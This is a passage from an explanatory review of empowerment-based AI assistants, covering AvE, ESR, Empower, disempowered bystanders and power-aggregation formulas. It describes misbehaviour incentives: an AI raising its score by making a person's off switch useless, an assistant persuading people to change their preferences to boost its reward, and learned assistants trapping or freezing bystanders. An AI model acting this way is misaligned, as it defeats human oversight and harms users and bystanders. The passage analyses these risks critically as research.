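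SBPR failed in the explosive kitchen because its agents rarely saw a hostile action. Li and Dennis set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 there, or about one hostile action every 95 episodes. PRIM accounts for the explosion at every step and weights it by $\lambda$, so the agent loses 10 points for each step of exposure, roughly what it gains from the riskier plan. A large $\lambda$ causes the opposite problem. At 0.25, SBPR agents face about 26 hostile actions per episode, but the penalty accounts for only one at a time.

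These results show that agents can learn to protect themselves against one bad action when they have a fallback. They provide much less evidence about whether agents can protect themselves against a partner that fails permanently. In Wang and colleagues' box task, the team usually loses almost no reward when a partner stops pushing for one step, so the partner's adversarial power is small, but the team loses the whole reward if the partner stops permanently. Li and Dennis leave longer failures to future work, along with experiments in games where agents have different goals. A search of preprints found no later study that repeats or extends their experiments.

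Rewarding influence and penalising adversarial power can have opposite effects on how much teammates rely on each other. Van der Heiden and colleagues' listener did better by relying on the speaker, while Li and Dennis's cooks worked more safely by relying on each other less. The better approach depends on whether an agent can do the task alone and how likely its partner is to fail.

In Li and Dennis's design, the penalty leads each agent to limit the power that others have over it, which could make an AI system less safe. A person with an off switch has a great deal of adversarial power over the system, so the system could raise its score by making the switch useless. To protect people, a designer would have to reverse the roles and penalise the AI for the damage it could do to them. Even then, the penalty could favour a harmful robot over a helpful one. If a person earns 1 point for entering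 the room and always tries the door, a robot that always unlocks it has an adversarial power of 1, because it could lock the door instead. A robot that always locks the door has an adversarial power of 0, because it is already doing as much harm as it can.

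## Simulated assistants and studies with human users

An assistive robot usually guesses a person's goal from their behavior and acts on the guess, which goes badly if the guess is wrong. Some researchers instead train assistants to increase a person's control over what happens and leave the choice of goal to the person. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and two of the others lead to the same place. The robot can give the person as much choice by opening the right two doors as by opening all four, without knowing where they want to go.

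### Spread as a substitute for empowerment

Assistance via Empowerment, which *AvE* stands for, adds a term to any other reward the assistant has:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_h(s).$$

$R_{\text{original}}$ covers general duties such as avoiding collisions, $\mathfrak{E}_h(s)$ is the person's empowerment, and the weight $c$ sets how much it counts.

Du and colleagues wanted the assistant to learn while a real person was using it, which left no time for a proper estimate of empowerment. They used a substitute that needs much less computation. A simulator plays out a few random action sequences from the current state, and the program computes the variance of the final states. On a simulated pendulum, this value was highest in the upright position, as true empowerment is.

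However, variance can come from chance as well as from the person's control. Suppose we write the person's position as 0 in the hall and 1 in the room, and they try the door half the time. The variance is 0.25 if the door is always unlocked and 0 if it is always locked. But a robot that ignored the person's actions and tossed a coin to decide where to put them would also produce a variance of 0.25, although the person would have no empowerment. Distance also distorts the measure. Two equally likely positions 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while ten equally likely positions spaced one metre apart have a variance of 8.25. If the person can choose freely among the positions, they have 1 bit of empowerment in the first case and 3.32 bits in the second. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute works only if noise is low and about the same in every state.

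### Freeing a trapped person

To compare their approach with goal inference, Du and colleagues simulated a person on a grid who heads straight for a goal but can't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. A goal-inference assistant starts with a list of candidate goals and updates the probability of each one whenever the person moves. The empowerment assistant has no list. It simulates 1,000 paths and counts the different end states, which is feasible in such a small world. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

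| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance of end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
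| Assistant knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so it never corrected the mistake. The empowerment assistant has a reason to move that block whatever the goal is, because moving it gives the person one more cell to stand on.

When its list of possible goals was short and correct, goal inference freed the person from the centre in about half as many steps as the more reliable method. The simulated person also makes goal inference look worse than it might be in practice, since a real person would point at the block or complain.

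### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues then tested the substitute that takes less computation with human players. In the video game Lunar Lander, a player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A computer copilot sees the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. It replaces the player's input only if it rates the best available action higher by more than a set margin. One version of the copilot was rewarded for successful landings. The other also received an empowerment bonus, calculated from 10 random simulated flights at each step.

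Both versions of the copilot were rewarded for landing between the flags, so both could learn to use the player's inputs as clues to where the flags were. The experiment tests whether an empowerment bonus improves a copilot that can infer the player's goal in this way. It does not show that the bonus can replace goal inference.

With simulated pilots, the benefit depended on the kind of error the pilot made. For a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. For one that repeated its previous action 85% of the time, the bonus made almost no difference (37.3% with it and 38.4% without).

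Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Du and colleagues don't report how often the same people landed without a copilot, so the study doesn't show how much either copilot helped.

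The empowerment bonus improved landings more clearly than it improved the players' sense of control. On a scale from 1 to 7, players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6), but after correction for the number of questions, this difference could have been due to chance. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over sideways movement.

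Du and colleagues tested weights for the empowerment bonus up to 10, and 0.001 worked best. When they set the weight too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because a craft in the air can still go in many directions, unlike one that has landed.

### When people want to give up options

Hovering illustrates a general objection to maximising people's empowerment. In a comment in an online debate about AI alignment, Stephen Zhao argues that people want to be able to commit to a decision and accept its consequences. His examples include tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree, all of whom knowingly give up most of their options for a while. An assistant that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to stop them.

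Du and colleagues did find a weight that worked, but they found it by counting successful landings, which required knowing what the players wanted. An assistant for everyday life would have no such score to tune against. Zhao also rejects choosing a better weight as a solution, because if too much empowerment makes the outcome worse, empowerment isn't safe to maximise.

Part of the problem comes from measuring empowerment again at every step. Suppose a person stands in a hall that opens onto two rooms, neither of which they can leave once inside. They can end up in the hall or either room, so they have $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of empowerment. An assistant that maximised this single value would keep both doors open, because locking either would remove an outcome. If the assistant is instead rewarded at every step for the person's current empowerment, the reward falls to 0 permanently once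 the person enters a room, so the assistant gains by delaying them. Du and colleagues' bonus works this way, because the copilot receives it at every step.

Measuring only once would avoid the incentive to delay, but somebody would have to decide when to measure. Zhao also considers having the assistant raise the person's empowerment until they intend to commit to something, then help them do it. The assistant would have to recognise that intention and work out what the person was committing to, which reintroduces goal inference when a mistake is hardest to undo.

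### Choice estimated by watching

The next methods try to avoid simulating a person's possible actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train an "altruistic" agent to help a "leader", another agent that has already learned to pursue its own goal. The altruistic agent learns only from watching what happens, and its only reward is the leader's amount of choice. Franzmeyer and colleagues define choice in three ways:

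- *Discrete choice* is the number of states that the leader might be in after $n$ steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, given the altruistic agent's actions. It counts likely states for more than unlikely ones.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The table applies them to a person who tries the door half the time:

| Door | Discrete choice | Entropic choice (bits) | Immediate choice (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
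|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unlocked | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Locked half the time | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.322 |
| Always locked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Entropic choice leaves out the altruistic agent's own unpredictability. Without this correction, the half-locked door would score 0.811 bits, and the robot would get credit for the randomness of its own lock. The correction doesn't remove noise from other sources, such as wind that sometimes blows the door shut.

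Immediate choice fails at the locked door because it assumes that every action leads to a different state. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue but found that the measure can still work well. The measure can also reward harm. Suppose the person wants to enter and tries the door 90% of the time when they know it is unlocked. When they know it is locked, trying and staying are equally useless, so they do each half the time. Their immediate choice is 0.469 bits with the door unlocked and 1 bit with it locked, so an assistant that maximised this measure would lock the door.

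In one test, a door stayed open only while the altruistic agent stood on a switch, and the leader's reward, an apple, was on the other side. The agent learned to hold the door open without knowing about the apple. In another test, the apple was in a dead end. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent got out of the leader's way, but with a shorter one it blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few places to go. The blocking is a simple case of the problem Zhao raised with the example of the submarine trip.

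The altruistic agents also played a game of tag, in which they protected the leader from pursuers. They did better than agents trained directly on the leader's reward, probably because the leader's amount of choice changes with every move, while captures are rare and give a learner little feedback. Measures of choice may therefore help an assistant learn even when its designers know the person's goal.

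### A robot moving among people

A person walking past a robot mostly needs it to stay out of the way. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) rewards a mobile robot both for reaching its destination and for the empowerment of the people around it. A robot that stops in a doorway limits the options of anyone who wants to go through, so the empowerment reward encourages it to wait somewhere else.

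People reached their destinations sooner, and the robot still moved efficiently towards its own. In an interactive study, participants considered the robot more social than robots using other leading methods. *Reward Shaping with Subgoals for Social Navigation* (2021) describes the empowerment term as a bias towards not getting in people's way. The objection from commitment matters less for this robot because it encounters each person only briefly and has its own destination to reach.

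### Learning which actions make a difference

Random simulated paths work less well as the world gets larger, because most random behaviour leads nowhere useful. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure the effect of what the person really does, which is effective empowerment. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains networks to produce three representations, each a list of numbers:

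1. $\phi(s,a_r,a_h)$ describes the future to expect from state $s$ when the robot does $a_r$ and the person does $a_h$.
2. $\phi'(s,a_r)$ describes the future to expect when the person's action is unknown.
3. $\psi(s_+)$ describes a state $s_+$ at a random later time.

The networks train by contrastive estimation, the matching test described earlier, which here pairs a present situation with a later state. After enough training, the score $\phi^{\top}\psi$ approximates the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is, given the current state and both actions, than it is in general. The score $\phi'^{\top}\psi$ does the same without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two:

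$$r = \left(\phi(s,a_r,a_h)-\phi'(s,a_r)\right)^{\top}\psi(s_+) \;\approx\; \log\frac{P(s_+\mid s,a_r,a_h)}{P(s_+\mid s,a_r)} + \text{constant}.$$

Suppose the robot unlocks the door and the person, who tries it half the time, ends up in the room. This outcome was certain given that the person tried the door, and had a probability of 1/2 without knowing whether they would, so the robot's reward is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, ignoring the constant. If the robot locks the door, the person ends up in the hall whatever they do, and the reward is zero. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to maximise the sum of these rewards over time. When Myers and colleagues had it consider only the current step, it did much worse.

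This reward depends on the person's habits as well as their surroundings. If the person at the unlocked door tries it 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.469 bits. An assistant could raise it to 1 bit by leaving the door alone and persuading the person to care less about the room, so that they try the door half the time. Potential empowerment doesn't create this incentive, because it is 1 bit in both cases. Myers and colleagues tested whether their assistants helped simulated people complete tasks, which wouldn't show whether an assistant could change what real people want.

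### From influence to reward

Influence is useful to a person only if it helps them get what they want. Myers and colleagues offer a theorem that connects the two. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the person's effective empowerment, added up over time and measured in nats, and let $J$ be the reward they obtain on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a long enough horizon, the theorem states that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

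The parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. If the inequality holds, a person with a lot of influence must also get a lot of reward.

The theorem assumes that the person's rewards are drawn uniformly from all the ways of dividing a fixed total among the states, so no state is more likely to matter than another. This assumption excludes cases like the switchboard that responds while the rooms are blocked, because it makes an arrangement of switches as likely to matter as a room. The theorem also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. The proof uses a strong form of this assumption, in which the person's location over a long horizon is independent of their current action, except for what the action reveals about their goals.

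Lasting choices don't fit this description. Suppose a person must choose one of two rooms and stay there permanently, and they choose almost at random because $\beta$ is only 0.1. Their choice determines their whole future, so their effective empowerment is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. But $J$ can't exceed 1, so the inequality would allow at most $(0.1/e)^2 \approx 0.0014$ nats. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about irreversible decisions, where bad help would do the most damage.

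### Obstacles and soup

Myers and colleagues first used Du and colleagues' block-moving task. With two blocks, ESR and the older method ended up with similar results, but ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Two methods designed to infer the person's goal or reward also failed on the harder versions.

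The other test used Overcooked, the cooking game, with images as input. The simulated partner had learned to imitate recorded play, which makes it more lifelike than a person who walks straight towards a goal. The table gives the average score in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Variance of end states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
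| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%, but a random assistant is a low standard. The table doesn't include an assistant trained directly on the score, which would show how much room for improvement remained. More strikingly, in the Cramped Room, the team did far worse with the variance method's assistant than with the random one, even though the method was supposed to give the assistant's partner more control.

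In the Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, and finishing that soup might have been quicker. The reward measures how much effect the partner's actions have, and adding to the partner's pot increased that effect.

ESR needs a record of the person's actions and learns by trial and error alongside them, so a real user would have to put up with a clumsy assistant during training. Myers and colleagues did not test it with people. They accept the objection from commitment, using the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent them from having children.

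### Stopping where the text becomes unpredictable

Programmers often use assistants that suggest how their code might continue. A suggestion can begin well and then run past a decision that the programmer wanted to make, leaving them to find and fix the wrong part. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train language models to stop before such decisions. Their method, called Empower, uses only existing text. It needs no simulator with several agents, and nobody has to rate the suggestions. For each finished program in the training data, it does the following:

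1. It picks a random point in the program.
2. A language model that sees only the text up to that point estimates the probability of each token that follows. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. The method multiplies these probabilities together and stops just before the product falls below $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a threshold that the researchers choose.
4. The assistant trains to write exactly this stretch of text.

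Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is 0.83 for the first four tokens and 0.33 for all five. With $\eta = 0.32$, the cut-off is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

The method is linked to empowerment through an upper bound, since the information that a programmer's next token carries about the later text can't exceed that token's entropy. If the token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, and the programmer gives up little effective empowerment by letting the assistant write it. The method estimates the entropy from a single observed token, which Ellis and colleagues call a rough approximation. It doesn't measure whether the programmer has more control afterwards.

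The predictability of text is an easily computed guide to where a person has something to decide, but it doesn't measure how much the decision matters to them. For example, most programmers might write "less than" where the correct program needs "less than or equal to". An assistant that fills in the common version takes over the one decision that matters. A variable's name, on the other hand, is hard to predict and recurs throughout the later text, but it has no effect on what the program does.

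### Simulated programmers

For the first evaluation, a larger language model played the programmer. In each round, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to 10 tokens itself, for at most 50 rounds per problem. The table shows how many of 554 competition problems it solved. "Next 20 tokens" is a baseline assistant trained to copy the next 20 tokens of each program, wherever that stretch happens to end:

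| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |

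Ellis and colleagues' headline result is that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success by an average of 192% over a baseline trained to copy examples (supervised fine-tuning). Their detailed results don't support that average. Over the 20-token baseline, success rose by an average of 117% with the Gemma programmer and 98% with the Llama programmer. Over a similar 10-token baseline, the average rises were 109% and 88%. Only two of the twelve comparisons behind these averages come within ten percentage points of 192%, both with the Llama assistant. In those two, success was 191% higher than with the 20-token baseline for the Llama programmer (28.2% against 9.7%) and 184% higher than with the 10-token baseline for the Gemma programmer (17.6% against 6.2%).

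The baseline is also weak. With the Llama programmer, all three assistants did worse after learning to copy 20 tokens than they did untrained. Empower raised this programmer's success by between 19% and 66% compared with the untrained assistants, a considerable improvement for a method that needs no feedback. But Ellis and colleagues don't report how many problems the simulated programmers solved alone, so their results can't show how much of the success was due to having an assistant.

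The test was also easier than helping an unfamiliar programmer, because the model that played the programmer had also written the programs used for training. Each assistant had therefore already learned from that model's style.

### Real programmers

Eighteen people then tried two assistants in a blind study. One was a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each participant worked on one of two small Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then returned to the same problem for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order.

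Fourteen of the eighteen participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Ellis and colleagues report a probability of 0.015 that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong in its favour. Counting equally strong results in either direction doubles the probability to about 0.03, which is still fairly good evidence of a real preference. Eleven participants found its suggestions more relevant, but chance could easily produce that result.

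| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions, but Empower made fewer, so each person accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. The benefit seems to have been fewer interruptions and less text to clean up. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved more of the problem or finished sooner, and the design would make this hard to measure, since everyone had worked on the problem before using an assistant.

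After Empower training, the simulated programmers accepted 67% (Gemma) or 32% (Llama) of the same model's suggestions, while the real programmers accepted 8%. Part of this gap comes from the threshold $\eta$. The simulations used 0.32, but participants in a pilot study preferred 4, which lets a suggestion continue until its probability falls to about 6%. The threshold can't explain the gap for the untrained model, which doesn't use one. The simulated programmers accepted 38% (Gemma) or 30% (Llama) of that model's suggestions, while real people accepted only 6% from its 20-token version.

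The instructions probably explain some of the difference. Ellis and colleagues told the simulated programmers to accept any helpful suggestion that introduced no bugs, and not to reject one for being short or minor. A real programmer can ignore a correct suggestion because they are in the middle of a thought. Empower did better than its competitors in both settings, but the simulation is still a poor guide to how often people want help.

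### Is empowerment enough?

Zhao's comment is part of a debate over a larger claim, that raising people's empowerment is almost all a safe and highly capable AI would need to do. Supporters argue that people can't fully describe their values, which also change over time, so an AI that locked in a mistaken version of them could do lasting damage. They add that health, knowledge and wealth help with nearly any long-term goal, so an AI that increased them could serve people well without learning what each person wants.

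Theorems by Turner and co-authors give this argument some support, since they show that most reward functions favour keeping options open in suitable environments. But a result about most possible goals may not apply to the goals of a particular person. Options matter most while the person is undecided or far from their goal. As they get closer, they increasingly have to give up options to get what they want, as a pilot does when landing.

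Supporters also argue that the technical obstacles to measuring human empowerment would equally hinder a dangerous AI, because a system that sought power for itself would need to estimate its own empowerment. This argument is less convincing, because an AI rewarded for something else can come to seek power without measuring it, whereas an assistant built to empower people depends on an accurate measure.

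In an extreme example from critics, an AI using the wrong measure could seat a person at a machine that encrypts everything they type and uses the result to decide the future of the universe. The person's empowerment would be enormous because every sequence of keystrokes would lead to a different future, but they would have no way to choose a future they liked. Measures based on goals would give this arrangement a low score, provided the list of goals was sensible.

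The choice of horizon is a problem even for an ordinary assistant. Zhao points out that an assistant with a short horizon would neglect the person's future, while one with a very long horizon would never let them spend money, because savings keep more options open. Supporters partly concede this and suggest using empowerment only for people's long-term wants and learning their short-term wants separately, which they expect to be easier. An assistant could then let someone buy an expensive dinner.

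They also argue that many apparent counterexamples are trade-offs within empowerment. A fence beside a staircase removes one option but prevents injuries that would remove many more. Similarly, someone who blocks their own future access to an addictive drug may protect their future control. But to account for the drug example, the AI needs a model of how people act against their own interests as well as a measure of options, because a perfectly rational person would lose nothing by having the drug available.

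The experiments fit the modest version of the claim better than the ambitious one. Du and colleagues' copilot combined a small empowerment bonus with a reward for landing, and the navigating robot had its own destination. Empower limited its assistant to text that the programmer was likely to write anyway. Franzmeyer and colleagues and Myers and colleagues trained assistants on choice or influence alone, but those assistants could do little more than hold doors, chase off pursuers, move blocks or carry ingredients, and they had no way to talk someone out of a decision.

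A more capable system would have those means, and the two sides disagree most about how it would use them. Supporters accept that an AI maximising people's empowerment might eventually try to change their minds or values, if these limited what they could do in future. They expect such changes to be mostly in people's long-term interest, but this assumes that having more power is what is good for people, which is the point in dispute. Zhao thinks the clearest conflict is over a person who wants to die. Euthanasia is legal in several countries, and some people think it is sometimes the right choice. Death removes every option, so an AI that valued only empowerment would try to prevent it, whatever the person's reasons.

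## When helping one person weakens another

An assistant rewarded for one person's empowerment treats everyone else as part of the surroundings. In the earlier example of a narrow doorway, two people who each step forward half the time get in each other's way and have 0.322 bits of empowerment each. An assistant that serves only one of them can shut the other in, which raises the first person's empowerment to 1 bit and reduces the other's to 0.

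In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined whether an assistant that helps one person weakens another person. They call the person being helped the *user* and the other person the *bystander*.

### Three agents on a grid

The Disempower-Grid environments are small grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn 1 point for reaching their own goal, and neither person's reward depends on the other's. An assistant that maximises empowerment can't see either goal.

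In some grids the assistant occupies a cell and can push adjacent boxes, or both push and pull them. In others it has no body and can move any box to a neighbouring open cell. One version can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

In the first version of the study, the user and the bystander learned their policies through reinforcement learning while the assistant moved at random. Yang and colleagues then froze both people's policies and trained the assistant. In the later version, the people follow a standard route-planning algorithm and don't learn. In both versions, the assistant adapts to people who can't adapt to it, as in Harris and Suo's experiments. Each assistant trains for 250 rounds, which takes about three minutes on one graphics card.

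### How the study measures disempowerment

The program estimates a person's empowerment by simulating each of their possible next actions many times. Everyone else acts at random throughout, and so does the person after the first action. The program records the person's final position after a set number of steps, then computes the mutual information between the first action and that position, treating every first action as equally likely.

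This estimate can be much lower than potential empowerment. Suppose a person in a long corridor can step left or right, and the program looks two steps ahead. A first step to the left leads either two cells left or back to the start, depending on the random second step. The first step therefore gives 0.5 bits of information about the final position. A person who chose both steps could reach any of three cells, so their potential empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

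The estimate also does not account for the assistant's learned policy. It is the same whether an assistant standing in a given cell always guards an exit or is about to leave it. The study is therefore better at measuring how the assistant rearranges the grid than at measuring the control it could exert but has not yet used.

The first version tests whether an assistant disempowers the bystander by comparing the average empowerment estimates from the first five rounds of training with those from the last five. It labels the assistant as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell, however small the changes. If an assistant reliably helped the user and had no effect on the bystander, random variation alone would produce this label in about half of the layouts.

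### A box in the hallway

In one grid, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander has to use a narrow hallway. The assistant can push and pull boxes. When it does nothing or moves at random, the bystander has more empowerment and earns more reward than the user. As the assistant learns to raise the user's empowerment, it pushes a box to the right, which shuts the bystander in the hallway, and never pulls the box back.

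The assistant didn't need to push the box. Yang and colleagues point out that it would have helped the user just as much by moving aside. But nothing in its reward favoured moving aside over blocking the hallway.

The same harm occurred with all four objectives Yang and colleagues tested, each of which rewards a measure of the user's empowerment or choice without using the user's goal. It also occurred with the other sets of assistant abilities. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. Limiting an assistant's abilities therefore does not reliably protect bystanders, because the limit may remove its ability to undo harm.

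The assistant that could freeze the bystander learned to do so more often as training went on. Runs with more freezing had higher user empowerment and lower bystander empowerment, probably because someone who can't move can't get in the user's way, as in the doorway example. The result shows that rewarding the user's empowerment can be enough to make an assistant use an available way to disable people. It doesn't show an assistant inventing one, because the designers had put the freeze action in the environment.

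### How often it happens

Yang and colleagues moved the goals and keys in the hallway grid to make 110 variations. A person has to pick up a key before their goal counts. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from pushing the box into place. The harm occurred whether the two people had the same goal or different ones, so a conflict between their goals didn't cause it. All 110 layouts share the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they are weak evidence about other buildings.

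The later version generates more varied grids and reports disempowerment in 27% to 96% of them, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. Under the first version's rule, a rate of 96% would be strong evidence of harm, but 27% would not.

These rates also depend on how the program builds each grid. It places walls at random, starts the user in a cell with few open neighbours and puts boxes beside them. It keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest route and discards any grid where the bystander can't reach their goal. Every grid therefore starts with a user who needs help and a bystander who has something to lose. The rates apply to that situation, and nobody knows how common it is in homes or offices. Yang and colleagues note that disempowerment required a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time.

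### Counting both people's empowerment

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for summed empowerment, the user's plus the bystander's. Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment and credit it to van der Heiden and co-authors, who instead measured the capacity of the agents' combined actions.

The remedy largely worked, though Yang and colleagues had expected it to fail. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, they report that the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Their appendix reverses the split, with a rise in 51 layouts and 55 that still met the definition of disempowerment. Where empowerment rose, it was on average 2.08% above its level with a random assistant. In the other layouts it averaged 0.59% below that level, which could easily be chance.

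The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only them. In the original hallway grid, the user still did better than with a random assistant.

The user's loss is puzzling if moving aside would have helped them just as much, because an assistant that maximised the sum perfectly could then have moved aside without making anyone worse off. Training may not have found this solution, or a free bystander may sometimes get in the user's way, so that the two people's interests do conflict in a narrow space. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and better training would fix only the first problem.

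Yang and colleagues add that the assistant needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd. They leave open whether an assistant should accept a loss for its user in order to protect others.

Another weakness of the sum is that it ignores who has the power. In the doorway example, shutting one person in raises the sum from 0.644 bits to 1, so an assistant that maximised the sum would shut that person in if it had no option with a higher sum.

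### Giving more weight to the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that takes its distribution into account. They start from each person's human power $I_h$, which depends on how many goals the person could reach and how reliably. Their measure of the whole group's present power is

$$P(s) = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

Each person adds a term that shrinks as their power grows, and a smaller sum gives a higher $P$. Someone with little power adds a large term, so raising their power increases $P$ the most. The parameter $\xi$, which must be positive, sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power.

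Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms, as they did for human power itself. $P$ must depend on everyone's power in the same way and rise whenever anyone's power rises. People whose power is the same in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. These requirements lead to a sum with one term per person. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave $P$ unchanged, so each term must approach 0 as that person's power grows. Discounting everyone's capabilities equally must not change how situations rank, and this restricts the terms to a few mathematical families. A further axiom, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise $P$, leaves only the exponential family. The logarithm makes power add up across unrelated environments when there is only one person.

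Suppose two people have 2 bits each, and an assistant could change this to 5 bits and 1 bit. The sum would rise from 4 to 6. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ is now

$$-\log_2\left(2^{-2}+2^{-2}\right) = 1,$$

and the change would make it

$$-\log_2\left(2^{-5}+2^{-1}\right) \approx 0.91.$$

A robot that maximised $P$ would therefore decline. It would decline even if the first person gained a thousand bits, because the second person's term alone would be $2^{-1}$, which equals the sum of the two original terms. In general, when two people start with equal power and $\xi = 1$, no gain for one can make up for the other losing a whole bit.

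### Protecting a person's last choice

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ because it protects a person's last choice between two options. Reducing someone's power from 1 bit to 0 raises their term from 1/2 to 1. The term of another person who already has at least 1 bit is at most 1/2, so no increase in that second person's power can make up for the loss.

The protection covers only one other person's gain. Heitzig and Potham prove in 2026 that it holds against the gains of $k$ others, who start with 1 bit each, if

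$$k \le 2^{\xi}-1.$$

At $\xi = 1$, this gives $k = 1$. If two people each rise from 1 bit to 3 while a third falls from 1 bit to 0, the sum of the terms falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so $P$ rises even though the third person has no choice left. With a thousand others, a gain of about 0.0015 bits each is enough to outweigh the same loss. To protect one person against the gains of a million others, $\xi$ would have to be about 20.

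Heitzig and Potham accept that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially in how strongly they oppose inequality. They defend the axioms by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone should have some choices that no benefit to others can override. But a robot following these axioms would not give one person an enormous range of new options if another person would lose one of their only two options. With a large $\xi$, one person's potential loss could block improvements for a whole city in this way.

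At $\xi = 1$, tiny gains for many people can outweigh one person's last remaining choice, and this problem is more serious in a large population. Raising $\xi$ makes this less likely but brings the least powerful person closer to having a veto. No value of $\xi$ gives everyone a firm right in a population of any size while still allowing ordinary compromises.

$P$ also requires a fixed list of people. Each person contributes a positive term that lowers $P$, so adding someone to the list lowers $P$ however powerful they are. If the list dropped people when they died, a death would raise $P$. A designer could keep the dead on the list with 0 bits, but would still need a rule for future generations. Heitzig and Potham expect such questions of population ethics to arise in very large settings but don't resolve them.

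### From present power to the robot's policy

A robot also has to weigh power now against power later, and certain outcomes against risky ones. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure starts with a total for one possible course of events,

$$D = \sum_{n\ge 0}\gamma_r^{n}\,2^{-\eta P_n},$$

where $P_n$ is the group's present power $n$ steps from now and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. The more power people keep, the smaller $D$ is. The measure then averages over everything that might happen:

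$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right].$$

A larger $\eta$ favours steady power over time, and a larger $\rho$ favours certainty. With both set to 1 and no discounting, two steps at $P = 1$ give $L = 0$, while a step at $P = 0$ followed by one at $P = 2$ gives $L = -0.32$. At $\rho = 1$, a program can calculate $L$ backwards from the end of a task, as it can with goal-attainment capability.

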